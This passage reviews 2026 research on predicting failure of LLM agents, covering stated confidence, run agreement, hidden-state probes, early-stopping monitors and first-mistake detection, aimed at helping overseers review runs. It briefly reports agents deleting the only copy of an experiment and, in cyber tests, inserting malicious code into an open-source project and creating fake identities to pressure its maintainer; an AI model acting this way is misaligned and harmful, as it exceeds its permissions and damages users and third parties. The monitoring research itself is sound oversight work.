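The fixed scorers are the length-normalised probability of the first action, P(True) and action-set consistency. Trajectory equivalence had only one scorer, so its average doesn't fall and is now the highest. The average for token probabilities falls the most. Choosing the best of twelve scores raises the AUROC even if none of them is informative. With the study's typical margin of error, the best of twelve independent, uninformative scores would have an AUROC of about 0.58 on average.

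The number of turns in a run is a strong baseline for every method here. It requires no extra computation, and on τ²-bench it did better on average than P(True) or action-set consistency and almost as well as trajectory equivalence, which needs three more runs. Bouchard and Chauhan didn't combine the turn count with the other scores, so it isn't clear how much the others add to it. Long runs also give samples more chances to differ, so agreement between samples may partly measure length.

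Scores varied widely between tasks. P(True) averaged 0.79 on the function-calling tasks but 0.44 on the airline tasks. On the airline tasks, the best agreement score beat the best self-assessment score for all five models, but the difference was clearly more than chance only for Qwen3.5-9B (0.87 versus 0.43). Most rankings within a single model and dataset are similarly uncertain. The 95% intervals typically extended 0.10 either side of the estimate, and 0.17 in the eight model-dataset combinations with fewer than 20 successes or fewer than 20 failures.

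Of the 240 token-probability results, 91 were below 0.5, meaning the measure tended to rank runs in the wrong order, and 21 of those had intervals entirely below 0.5. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom, the average sequence probability scored 0.73 and the sequence probability of the first action scored 0.23. An overseer could raise the 0.23 to 0.77 by reversing the first-action ranking, but would need labelled runs to know to do so.

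### When failed runs agree

Agent runs, like single answers, can agree because they share the same error. In Bouchard and Chauhan's τ²-bench experiments, two successful runs were judged equivalent 95% of the time, two failed runs 40%, and a successful and a failed run 22%.

These rates mean that a lucky success can look riskier than a repeated failure. If an agent never solves a task, about 40% of its samples match the failed reference run. If the reference run succeeds but all three samples fail, about 22% match. At these average rates, a successful run scores higher than a repeated failure only if the agent solves the task more than about a quarter of the time. This may explain why trajectory equivalence scored only 0.34 for GPT-4o-mini on telecom, where the agent succeeded on 11% of tasks.

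Average equivalence was 0.96 on tasks that an agent solved in all four runs, 0.40 on tasks it solved in only some of them, and 0.40 on tasks it never solved. High equivalence therefore identifies the tasks an agent can do reliably, but low equivalence hardly separates the tasks it sometimes solves from those it never does. A reviewer could reasonably leave a run with full agreement unread, but equivalence is much less useful for deciding which of the doubtful runs to read first.

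Repeated failures in agents vary more than consistent errors in single answers, because a refund can fail in many ways while a wrong date can be identical in every sample. This is probably why the equivalence of failed runs is 0.40 instead of close to 1.

More samples might improve the scores. Going from one sample to three raised the average AUROC of trajectory equivalence on τ²-bench from 0.63 to 0.68, and several of the agreement scores were still rising at three. But for Qwen2.5-7B on airline tasks, where it never solved 31 of the 50, the AUROC of action-based agreement fell further below 0.5 with more samples.

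### Final confidence on research tasks

Self-assessment did much better in *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested five open models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters on long research tasks. The models had a search tool and a tool for reading web pages. The questions came from BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online; its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-zh; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The agent could make up to 80 tool calls per run and stated its confidence from 0 to 100 at each step.

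The confidence stated at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85 over the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, ranging from 0.74 to 0.92. It beat every score based on token probabilities in all 15. Confidence stated earlier in the run was much less informative. By the end of the run, stated confidence had risen an average of 15 points from its mean over the first 70% of the run in correct runs, and had fallen an average of 6 points in incorrect ones.

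Final confidence was still far too high, averaging 65% with an average calibration error of 0.34. A high threshold can compensate for this overconfidence. When Li and colleagues treated every finished run with less than 90% confidence as a failure, 88% of the flagged runs had failed, and the flags covered 76% of all failures. Lowering the threshold to 80% raised the share of flagged runs that had failed to 95%, but cut the share of failures caught to 46%. About 62% of all runs failed, so a reviewer choosing runs at random would also have found failures most of the time.

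For two of the models, Li and colleagues also compared final confidence with ten measures of agreement across eight runs. The table shows the best of the ten in each case.

| Model and benchmark | Final stated confidence | Best agreement measure, eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, BrowseComp | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, BrowseComp-zh | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.76 | 0.78 |
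| GLM-4.7, BrowseComp | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| GLM-4.7, BrowseComp-zh | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| GLM-4.7, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.74 | 0.82 |

On both browsing benchmarks, the confidence an agent stated in a single run predicted correctness better than agreement across eight runs did, even when the best agreement measure was picked after seeing the results. Part of the reason may be that stated confidence can differ between a right and a wrong run of the same question, while semantic entropy gives both runs the same score. On Humanity's Last Exam, agreement did better, by a large margin for GLM-4.7. Many of those questions depend more on expert reasoning than on finding a page, so an agent may have less outside evidence that its answer is wrong.

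### Why the two studies may differ

Bouchard and Chauhan found that self-assessment was unreliable on customer-service tasks, but Li and colleagues found it was the best method on research tasks. Model size can't fully explain the difference, although the research study used mostly larger models, which tend to judge their own work better. Qwen3.5-27B's final confidence scored between 0.80 and 0.92 on the research benchmarks. In a preliminary test in *From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the same model's stated confidence scored 0.49 on τ²-bench's airline tasks and 0.52 on its retail tasks.

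The kind of task probably matters more. A research question has one short answer, and BrowseComp questions contain several clues the answer must fit. An agent that has found no answer that fits them all has good reason to report low confidence. A customer-service agent that has misread the refund policy may have no sign of its mistake, and will then report in its closing message that it did everything correctly. The customer-service agent also has to guess what a simulated customer wants, and some failures may come from the simulator.

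Li and colleagues have evidence that self-assessment can work even when an agent changes its environment. On TerminalBench 2.0, where agents work by running commands on a computer, final confidence scored between 0.79 and 0.87 for three models. Command-line tasks often give an agent direct feedback, such as an error message or a failed test. Self-assessment seems to benefit from evidence within the run that shows whether the work succeeded.

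How the researchers asked for confidence may also have affected the results. Li and colleagues had the agent report its confidence while it worked, whereas Bouchard and Chauhan gave the model a finished transcript and told it to answer without reasoning first. The model might have done better if it could have checked the transcript against the policy before answering.

The agreement scores are also hard to compare, because Li and colleagues compared short answers from eight runs, while Bouchard and Chauhan compared whole runs with only three samples. Running the same agents on both kinds of task, with the same questions about confidence, would show how much each difference matters. Until then, an overseer should treat an AUROC of 0.85 as a result for research agents and test self-assessment separately on other work.

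### Reading the structure of one run

Other methods look for signs of trouble in how a run unfolds, such as the agent repeating the same search, ignoring an error message or drifting from the task. These signs are all visible in a single transcript.

Ma and colleagues turn the run into a graph. Each instruction, action, tool call and observation is a node, and links show how earlier events bear on the current step. For example, a link can mark a repeated action or feedback that reported an error. Each node starts with its own uncertainty, which is token entropy for the agent's steps and signs such as errors or empty results for the environment's responses. With the default settings, the score at step $t$ is

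$$R_t = U_t + 0.7\,G_t + 0.3\,m_t$$

Here $U_t$ is the step's own uncertainty, $G_t$ is a weighted average of the scores of linked earlier events, and $m_t$ is an average of all earlier scores, with more weight on recent ones. The weights in $G_t$ depend on the type of link and its age. An error message from two steps back has a strength of 0.85, which is reduced by a fifth for its age, to 0.68. An ordinary link to the previous step has a strength of only 0.35. An old error can therefore keep the score high even when the agent's latest tokens show little uncertainty.

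On τ²-bench, TerminalBench 2.0 and GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, the graph method's AUROC averaged 0.71 over six models, compared with 0.64 for token entropy and 0.66 to 0.67 for three earlier methods that carry uncertainty from step to step (SAUP, Tracer and UProp). AUROC varied far more between models than between methods, with the graph method ranging from 0.58 on gpt-oss-120b to 0.86 on Gemma 4 31B.

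Some of the gain comes from the links. Replacing them with random ones lowered the AUROC on MiniMax-M2.7 from 0.72 to 0.68, the same as removing the graph. But the comparison doesn't include run length or final stated confidence. In failed runs, the steps Ma and colleagues judged riskiest were nearly always repetitions of earlier ones. Agents that repeat themselves tend to have long runs, so counting turns might catch many of the same failures.

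Other evidence on carrying uncertainty forward is discouraging. Bouchard and Chauhan adapted SAUP to their runs, and the best version averaged 0.43 on τ²-bench, worse than using the last action's probability. They lacked the separate reasoning text and training labels that the original method uses, so this isn't a fair test of SAUP itself, but it suggests that these methods depend on details of the setup that an overseer may not be able to reproduce.

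Other methods train a classifier on features of the whole run. Holistic Trajectory Calibration, described by Lin and colleagues, fits a simple model to features ranging from the run's overall trend to its stability from moment to moment. Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin, in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents via Semantic Abstraction Trajectories*, use only the text of the agent's reasoning. They split it into chunks and ask a language model which of two chunks is more detailed. A ranking model turns many of these comparisons into a score for each chunk. Plotted in order, the scores form a curve that shows how the agent moves between broad plans and small details, and a classifier predicts failure from the curve's shape.

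This score predicted the failures of a software-engineering agent with an AUROC of 0.89. Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin also used it to reject weak attempts at science-olympiad problems. With five attempts per problem from DeepSeek-V3.2, accuracy rose from 58.2% to 68.0%, and the score did better than length alone at every rejection rate, which few other methods here have done. It failed on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on reasoning from Qwen3-30B, so an overseer would need labelled runs from their own agent to train the classifier and to check that it works on that agent.

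## Warning of failure while a run is in progress

A score for a finished run helps reviewers find damage, but preventing damage requires a warning while the agent is still working. A monitor can then use only the prefix, the part of the run that has already happened. Because an agent may still notice that it has opened the wrong client's file, or may fail at the next step after doing everything right, a monitor can at best estimate what fraction of the possible continuations would succeed.

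A live monitor also checks the same run repeatedly, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. If the monitor has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a good run at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 200 steps is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

Keeping this chance down to 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.026% per step.

Real checks aren't independent, because each prefix contains all the earlier ones. A 1% false alarm rate per step could therefore affect anywhere from 1% of good runs, if the same runs trigger every false alarm, to all of them, if the false alarms fall on different runs. An overseer has to measure how many good runs trigger at least one alarm.

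### Stopping runs early

*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a monitor that checks an agent after each of its first six rounds. A round is one action and the environment's response. Each round has its own linear probe, which reads the hidden state at the last token of the agent's action and estimates the chance that the run will fail. If the estimate exceeds that round's threshold, the monitor stops the run.

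The method sets its thresholds to avoid stopping runs that would have succeeded. Recall is the share of those runs that pass all six checks. For each round, the method takes a target such as 98% and finds the lowest threshold that, with 95% confidence, lets at least that share of successful runs through. It then tries 46,656 combinations of round targets on separate tasks and keeps the one that saves the most tokens while overall recall stays at least two percentage points above the overseer's target.

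Ruan and colleagues tested three small models on TextCraft, a text game about crafting items from recipes, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each model completed 800 runs in each environment. The table shows the percentage of generated tokens saved, averaged over 20 random divisions of the tasks.

| Environment and model | Best single check, 90% recall | Six checks, 90% recall | Six checks, 95% recall |
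|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1 | 60.2 | 45.0 |
| TextCraft, Llama 3.2 3B | 22.0 | 34.7 | 17.2 |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9 | 47.3 | 26.8 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2 | 35.9 | 20.6 |
| WebShop, Llama 3.2 3B | 2.8 | 24.7 | 13.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3 | 54.9 | 41.5 |

Several checks work better than one because failures become predictable at different times. On TextCraft, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.86 after the first round. On WebShop, the AUROC of the probe for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.59 after one round to 0.90 after three. The scores in the table also used visible behaviour, such as token probabilities and error messages, but the probes did just as well without it. Behaviour alone was much weaker, and saved 9.9% of tokens at 95% recall for Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop.

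The average recall was close to its target in every setting, but individual monitors sometimes missed it. An overseer who wants a guarantee can test the finished monitor on new runs. To certify a recall of $\rho$ with 95% confidence, the number of successful runs in this test must be at least

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln \rho}$$

This gives 149 successful runs for 98% recall and 299 for 99%. With the 114 successes in Ruan and colleagues' example, the highest target anyone could certify is about 97.4%. These figures assume the monitor stops none of the successful runs in the test. If it stops one, certifying 99% takes 473 successful runs.

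When successes are scarce, the thresholds become so conservative that the monitor saves few tokens. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in 106 of 477 attempts, and the monitor saved 2.4% of tokens at a 95% target. This failure is safe, but the overseer gets almost no benefit from collecting the training data. Ignoring the compute used for monitoring, the tokens spent on 800 training runs are recovered after about 1,300 new runs if the monitor saves 60% of tokens, and after 8,000 if it saves 10%.

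A 90% target would be useless at the bank. Of its 5,000 daily runs, 4,800 succeed, so the monitor could stop 480 good runs a day to catch some of the 200 bad ones. Even with a 99% target, it could stop 48 good runs a day. Early stopping suits agents that fail often and do no harm when a run is left unfinished.

### Confidence before the end of a run

Li and colleagues looked for early warnings in stated confidence and token probabilities instead of hidden states. The agent's confidence at the last step of a research task predicted failure well, but halfway through the run no signal had an average AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, every signal was still below 0.70. Using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway AUROC to only 0.62, and classifiers that combined five signals did no better than confidence alone.

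Li and colleagues attribute this to changes in search direction. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for those who had taught Nobel laureates, and found a good lead only when it combined the clues. Its early confidence of 65% to 70% referred to searches it later abandoned.

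A search for phrases like "let me try a different approach" found at least one such change in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with 8.5 per run on average. The true figures are probably higher, because the search found only 76% of the changes that people had marked in a sample. Confidence became more informative after the last change in a run. On tasks of medium difficulty, its AUROC was 0.54 one step before that change and 0.82 five steps after it. The rise was similar on easy and hard tasks.

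This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. Five steps after its last change of direction, an agent is also closer to the end of the run and has seen more evidence, so confidence might have improved anyway. A live monitor can't use the pattern directly, because nobody knows during a run whether a change of direction will be the last.

The wording of the question could also have weakened the early results. In the main experiments, Li and colleagues asked how likely the current step was to find relevant information, not whether the run would succeed. They saw the same weak start and late rise with two other prompts that did ask about the final answer, but they tested these with only one model, on the two browsing benchmarks.

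Agents that worked at a command line gave better early signals of failure. On TerminalBench 2.0, stated confidence halfway through a run had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78. Half of these runs contained a change of direction, and the average was 2.1 changes per run. Commands alter files, so an early mistake can constrain everything the agent does afterwards, whereas a fruitless web search only wastes time.

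A second model that reads the run may also give earlier warnings than the agent's own confidence. When GLM-5.1 looked for repeated failed searches in GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs, its AUROC was 0.68 at the halfway point, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's confidence.

*TRACER* (2026) reports much earlier warnings on τ²-bench. With Gemini 2.5 agents, its risk score typically crossed the failure threshold within the first 3% to 13% of a run, while other measures often took 25% to 60%. But the time of the first alarm is meaningful only alongside the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that flagged every run at its first step would warn even earlier. Ma and colleagues found that the same method was only moderately accurate even on finished runs, so very accurate early warnings would be surprising.

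### Hard tasks and failing runs

A monitor that gives high risk scores to runs that later fail may be detecting something going wrong in the run, or only that the task is hard. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) separate these possibilities in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* by comparing repeated runs of the same task by the same model.

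They illustrate the problem with two programming tasks from Django, a web framework. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor could ignore what happens in each run and assign every run its task's failure rate, 0.1 for the easier task and 0.9 for the harder one.

The ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs of one failure and one success. In 81 of them, the failure is on the harder task and the success is on the easier one, so the predictor orders the pair correctly. It gets one pair wrong, the single failure on the easier task and the single success on the harder one. The other 18 pairs compare runs of the same task, which have equal scores, so each counts as half. The total is 90 out of 100, an AUROC of 0.900.

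This is the pooled AUROC, which compares failures and successes from all tasks. The within-task AUROC uses only the 18 pairs from the same task, and here it is exactly 0.500. If $w$ is the share of pairs that come from the same task and model, then

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

where $A_{\text{cross}}$ is the AUROC over all the other pairs. In the Django example $w$ is 0.18, but benchmarks contain hundreds or thousands of tasks. The largest $w$ that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report for their main datasets is 0.00068. There, improving the within-task AUROC from 0.5 to a perfect 1 would raise the pooled figure by only 0.0003.

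The paper's largest dataset contains 80,036 programming runs by three Llama 3 models. The table shows how well a classifier predicted failure from the early part of each run, using features such as message lengths, errors and repeated actions.

| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
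| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Only the task's failure rate for that model | 0.95 | 0.50 |

On 67,074 programming runs by a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from turn 2 to turn 20, while the pooled AUROC was about 0.67. Existing monitors did no better. EarlyEval, a published system for predicting failure early, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on these runs before the agent had done anything. Its within-task AUROC was 0.49 to 0.52 after one step and below 0.58 at the end of the run.

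Task difficulty can also raise pooled AUROC outside programming. On τ²-bench, scoring each run by how often the same agent failed its other attempts at that task gave a median pooled AUROC of 0.855. Bouchard and Chauhan, and Li and colleagues, also pooled many tasks in their results for finished runs, so part of their AUROC could reflect task difficulty.

Hidden states might still contain signs of failure that behaviour doesn't reveal. To test this, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, each of which attempted the same 500 programming tasks ten times. They trained linear probes on the hidden state of the last token after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns, at four layers for Laguna. The average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. The Laguna data rule out a value of about 0.554 or more, but not a weak signal of around 0.53.

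The hidden states did contain other information. Probes could identify which software project the agent was working on almost perfectly, and could read off the length of the run so far. On Laguna, a baseline that used only this length had a higher pooled AUROC than the best probe at every checkpoint, but its within-task AUROC was just 0.50. The probe tests on Laguna left out runs longer than 16,000 tokens to save memory, so the results may not apply to the longest runs.

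Warnings improved as runs went on and were better for weaker agents. Among Llama runs of at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. Across 17 models on another benchmark, the AUROC ranged from 0.83 for the weakest to 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. These models differ in many ways besides ability, so this is only a correlation, but it is discouraging for monitoring the strongest agents.

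### When stopping a run pays

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also used saved runs to simulate an agent with a limited number of tokens and many tasks to solve. If a monitor stopped a run, only the tokens used up to that point counted toward the limit.

The most effective policy favoured tasks with a high expected success rate per token. With two million tokens, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 162 tasks under this policy, compared with 53 when it took tasks in turn. The estimates of success came from the other model's record. The policy also used each task's average token use from the saved runs, which an overseer wouldn't have for new tasks.

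Adding a monitor to this policy on Laguna didn't help. With the monitor, the policy solved an average of 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks, depending on the budget, though these differences could be due to chance. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then simulated monitors of known accuracy to find how good one would have to be. Stopping runs after five turns increased the number of solved tasks only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens, or 0.93 with five million. Real monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55 at that point in a run.

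The requirement is probably so high because the policy has already put off the tasks that usually fail. Most of the runs it starts have a good chance of success, so a mistaken stop does a lot of harm. With a larger budget, the agent reaches harder tasks, and stopping becomes more useful. On the Qwen3-Coder runs, even a perfect monitor didn't help until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

These thresholds are for stopping runs to save tokens. The bank can't put off its difficult clients, so a monitor there would more likely pause a run for someone to review. Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how disruptive it is and how serious a mistake it might prevent. A monitor that only identifies difficult clients could still help choose which runs to review, but the bank could make that choice before the agent starts.

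### Do the studies conflict?

Ruan and colleagues found that hidden states predict failure from the first round, while Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found almost no signal after ten turns. Much of the apparent conflict comes from how the results were scored. Ruan and colleagues report AUROCs pooled over tasks. No task appeared in both their training and test data, so the probes couldn't memorise particular tasks, but they could still learn what hard tasks tend to look like.

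Recognising hard tasks can also save a lot of tokens. In the Django example, suppose every run uses the same number of tokens and a monitor stops all ten runs of the harder task after the first step. The monitor keeps nine of the ten successes and saves nearly half the tokens, so it meets a 90% recall target even though its within-task AUROC is 0.5. The savings that Ruan and colleagues measured are real, but they don't show that the probes could tell a failing run from a successful run of the same task.

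There are some signs that they could. On WebShop, the AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.59 to 0.90 in two rounds, although the shopping request hadn't changed. The probe could have detected a mistake the agent had just made. It could also have been responding to search results that showed the request was hard to satisfy, which would be true of every run of that task.

Model strength and run length could explain some of the remaining difference. Ruan and colleagues used models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and weaker agents seem to fail more visibly. Their WebShop runs lasted at most ten rounds, so the third round could be a third of the way through or more, while five turns may be a much smaller part of a programming run. The probes probably don't explain the difference, since both studies used linear probes on the last token.

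The low AUROCs that Li and colleagues found early in a run are also pooled across tasks, so their signals were poor even at recognising hard tasks. They didn't test hidden states, so their result doesn't contradict that of Ruan and colleagues. Their most successful model, Kimi K2.6, had the highest AUROC halfway through a run, at 0.67, which is some evidence against the idea that stronger agents are harder to predict. The TerminalBench results are better, but task difficulty might account for many of them, since EarlyEval reached 0.72 on programming tasks before the agent had acted.

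Results also depend on how a study defines "early". Li and colleagues measured progress as a fraction of the finished run, which is unknown while the run is in progress. Checkpoints defined this way can leak information about the run's final length. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a monitor called Automata, it scored 0.63 a quarter of the way through each run, but 0.57 at a fixed turn at about the same point. Final length alone scored 0.61.

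Ruan and colleagues have four or eight runs of every task, which is enough to calculate a within-task AUROC. Publishing it, along with the savings from a predictor that reads only the task description, would settle most of the disagreement about their own models. Testing whether the result extends to much stronger agents would require new runs. For now, an overseer should assume that a high pooled AUROC early in a run mostly reflects task difficulty.

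### Finding the first mistake

A monitor could look for the step where the run goes wrong instead of predicting the outcome. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in runs from software engineering, command-line work and biological data analysis, then tested whether six large models could find it.

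The models picked the exact step in 7% to 27% of failed runs on software engineering and in 23% to 32% on command-line work. Allowing an error of three steps raised the best results to 49% and 54%, respectively. The best model found 63% on biology, but those runs were much shorter. The models tested included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and newer ones may do better. However, these models could read the whole run, while a live monitor would have to recognise the mistake without seeing its consequences.

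Scout, a 4-billion-parameter model that Rahman and colleagues trained on labelled runs, located first mistakes more accurately than the larger models. It also helped choose between finished attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where picking the attempt it rated highest gave a success rate of 90.2%, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose from the same attempts.

Even a perfect detector of first mistakes wouldn't reliably predict failure, because agents can recover. Software engineering agents still solved the task 72% of the time after a first mistake, often because a failing test exposed the error. Most of the runs a monitor stopped at that point would therefore have succeeded. Command-line agents recovered only 19% of the time, so the same alarm would be much more useful for them. About 43% of failed runs had no single turning point.

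A monitor could wait for a second mistake before issuing a warning. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. In command-line work, the figures were 5% and 58%. Several bad steps in a row are therefore a stronger sign of trouble than one, but waiting for them leaves less time for a warning to help.

Some harm occurs in runs that don't count as failures. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions, three-quarters of them irreversible. In one run, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long experiment, but the benchmark still counted the task as solved. If a monitor were trained to predict task failure, this run would count as a safe example in its training data.

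Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, looked for a different step, the one after which the model can no longer recover. They took wrong solutions to math problems from 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, restarted the model from many points in each solution, and counted how often it reached the right answer. They defined the point of no return as the first step after which this rate stays at or below 10%.

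These steps usually come about 70% to 75% of the way through, so a simple rule that always guesses a late step is hard to beat. On the smaller model, a probe trained to find the step did no better than this rule in any of ten training runs. Averaging several probes produced a small gain in one of two versions. The labels may partly explain these results, as they came from only 4 to 16 restarts at each point.

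What a live monitor could detect is also limited, because the point of no return is defined by what happens later in the same attempt. Two runs with identical prefixes can therefore have different points of no return. A monitor can estimate the chance of recovery from the current prefix, but it may be unable to predict whether this particular run will recover. Restarting the model from each point measures the chance of recovery directly, but it brings back the extra computation of repeated sampling.

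### Scoring a forecast at every step

If an overseer acts when the estimated chance of failure passes some level, the estimates have to be accurate at every step. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reduces a run's confidence scores to one number, such as the last, before measuring calibration. This can hide bad forecasts at individual steps. If an agent states 90% confidence, then 90%, then 20%, and fails, its last forecast looks good, but anyone who relied on the first two was misled.

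Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, instead score every forecast against the final outcome. If $F_t$ is the stated chance of success at step $t$ and $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the run's score is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,\big[\,Y \ln F_t + (1-Y)\ln(1-F_t)\,\big]$$

The weights $w_t$ add up to 1, and by default earlier steps count more. For three steps, they are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Scores closer to zero are better. The agent in the example scores $-1.96$, whereas an agent that said 50% throughout would score $-0.69$. A forecaster gets the best average score only by giving the true chance of success at every step.

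Raghu and colleagues applied this to Gemma 4 31B on τ²-bench, where the model nearly always stated a confidence of 90%, 95% or 100%. These confidences were far too high, and recalibrating them improved the score by 5.67 but changed the AUROC by only 0.01. The recalibrated forecasts beat a constant forecast of the average success rate by just 0.008, so they contained almost no information about which runs would succeed.

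Unfinished runs complicate the scoring. On WebShop, after excluding runs that ended in formatting errors, Raghu and colleagues had 163 completed runs and 145 that reached the step limit. Scoring only the completed runs would leave out nearly half the data. The unfinished runs were three times as long on average, and probably harder, but the agent's confidence was about the same in both groups. Evaluators could continue each unfinished run several times to estimate its chance of success. Counting every unfinished run as a failure is simpler, but it penalises high confidence even where the run might have succeeded.

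Neither remedy is sound when the monitor stops runs that look likely to fail. The overseer never learns how many of them would have succeeded, and the remaining data make the agent look better than it is. Where it is safe, the overseer could let a random share of flagged runs continue and record the results. Those results would show which flags were false alarms and provide labels for retraining the monitor.

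## When running the agent again is expensive or changes its environment

An overseer could measure a run's chance of success directly by continuing it several times from the same point, but an agent's actions can change the things it works on. Suppose one agent pays a supplier's invoice, another edits a code repository that it shares with a team, and a third searches the web for a product's current price. The overseer wants to know how often each agent would have acted differently from the same starting point, but a second run may not start there.

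If the payment agent runs again, it may pay the invoice twice. It may instead find the first payment in the ledger and stop, in which case the two runs would disagree even if the agent would always make the same payment from the original state.

When the coding agent runs a second time, the repository already contains the first run's edits, along with anything colleagues have changed since. If the first run fixed the bug, the second has nothing to fix. The second run could also trigger new builds or overwrite a colleague's work.

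A second web search is usually harmless, but the web may have changed. Suppose the price changes between runs 30% of the time and the agent always reports exactly what the page shows. The runs disagree 30% of the time, although the agent's behaviour hasn't varied at all. If $Y$ is the number a run produces and $S$ is the state of the environment, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid S)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S]\big)$$

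The first term is the agent's own variation in a fixed environment, and the second is the variation caused by changes in the environment. Rerunning the agent live measures only the sum of the two.

Live reruns also give an agent more chances to do harm. In a report on cybersecurity tests in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts (quoted in Willison, 2026). Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that some agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. At that rate, three extra runs would add about half an incident on average. The models were attempting hacking tasks with their safety filters off, so the rate should be much lower for ordinary agents.

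### Five procedures

An overseer can rerun the agent in the live environment, in a restored copy or against a simulator. Instead of rerunning the agent, the overseer can sample its next action without executing it, or feed the recorded tokens back through the model and read the model's hidden states.

| Procedure | What it estimates | Cost | Side effects | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
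| Live rerun | agreement between runs, including the effect of changes in the environment | whole runs and tool fees | repeats real actions | failures that recur in every run |
| Rerun from a restored copy | agreement between runs from the same starting state | whole runs and the copy | none, if the copy contains everything the agent can change | recurring failures, and those caused by anything outside the copy |
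| Rerun against a simulator | agreement between runs in the simulator's version of the environment | whole runs and the simulator's computation | none | recurring failures, and those the simulator doesn't reproduce |
| Sampling the next action | stability of one decision, given the run so far | several short outputs per step | none | later consequences, and earlier mistakes that every sample builds on |
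| Replaying recorded tokens | whatever a probe predicts about the run that happened | one reading of the transcript, plus labelled runs to train the probe | none | failures unlike those in the probe's training data |

An overseer who wants to apply a probe to a finished run but didn't save the hidden states can recover them by replaying the transcript. The model reads the recorded tokens, including the tool results, and generates nothing. Apart from small rounding differences, the same tokens produce the same hidden states, so a replay can't show what else the agent might have done. At the invented prices used earlier, rereading the 100,000 tokens of a 50-step run would cost $0.20, compared with $1.40 for another run. If the agent's software shortened the history during the run, the overseer has to feed in what the model saw at each step, which may take several readings.

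A replay can't be more accurate than the probe it uses, and probes on early hidden states barely distinguished failing from successful runs of the same programming task. Lin and colleagues point out that examining a model's internals can't measure the uncertainty that comes from noise in its tools or changes in its environment. If a payment service randomly fails one time in twenty, the agent's hidden states before the call can't be used to predict which payments will fail.

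Lin and colleagues argue that the key question during a run is whether changing the agent's behaviour now would alter the outcome, not how likely the run is to fail. An overseer can test this more directly with restored copies than with the other procedures. Suppose the overseer makes 40 copies of a run at step 20, lets 20 continue unchanged and corrects the agent in the other 20. If 8 of the unchanged copies and 18 of the corrected ones succeed, stepping in is worthwhile. If 8 succeed in each group, the unchanged run is as likely to fail as in the first case, but this correction doesn't help.

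### Sampling the next action

Bouchard and Chauhan tested next-action sampling on GPT-4o-mini's recorded runs of the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench. At each of the 647 points where the agent had chosen an action, they gave the model the transcript so far and sampled five next actions at a temperature of 0.7, without executing them or calling the simulated customer. They measured how often the samples matched the type or name of the action the agent had taken, and scored each run by its average or lowest match rate.

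The best of the five scores, average agreement on action names, had an AUROC of 0.588. The others ranged from 0.568 to 0.581. Only 12 of the 50 runs succeeded, so the 95% interval around 0.588 is roughly 0.40 to 0.78 by a standard approximation. An experiment would need about 480 tasks with the same success rate to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true AUROC of 0.588 from guessing. Bouchard and Chauhan describe the test as underpowered.

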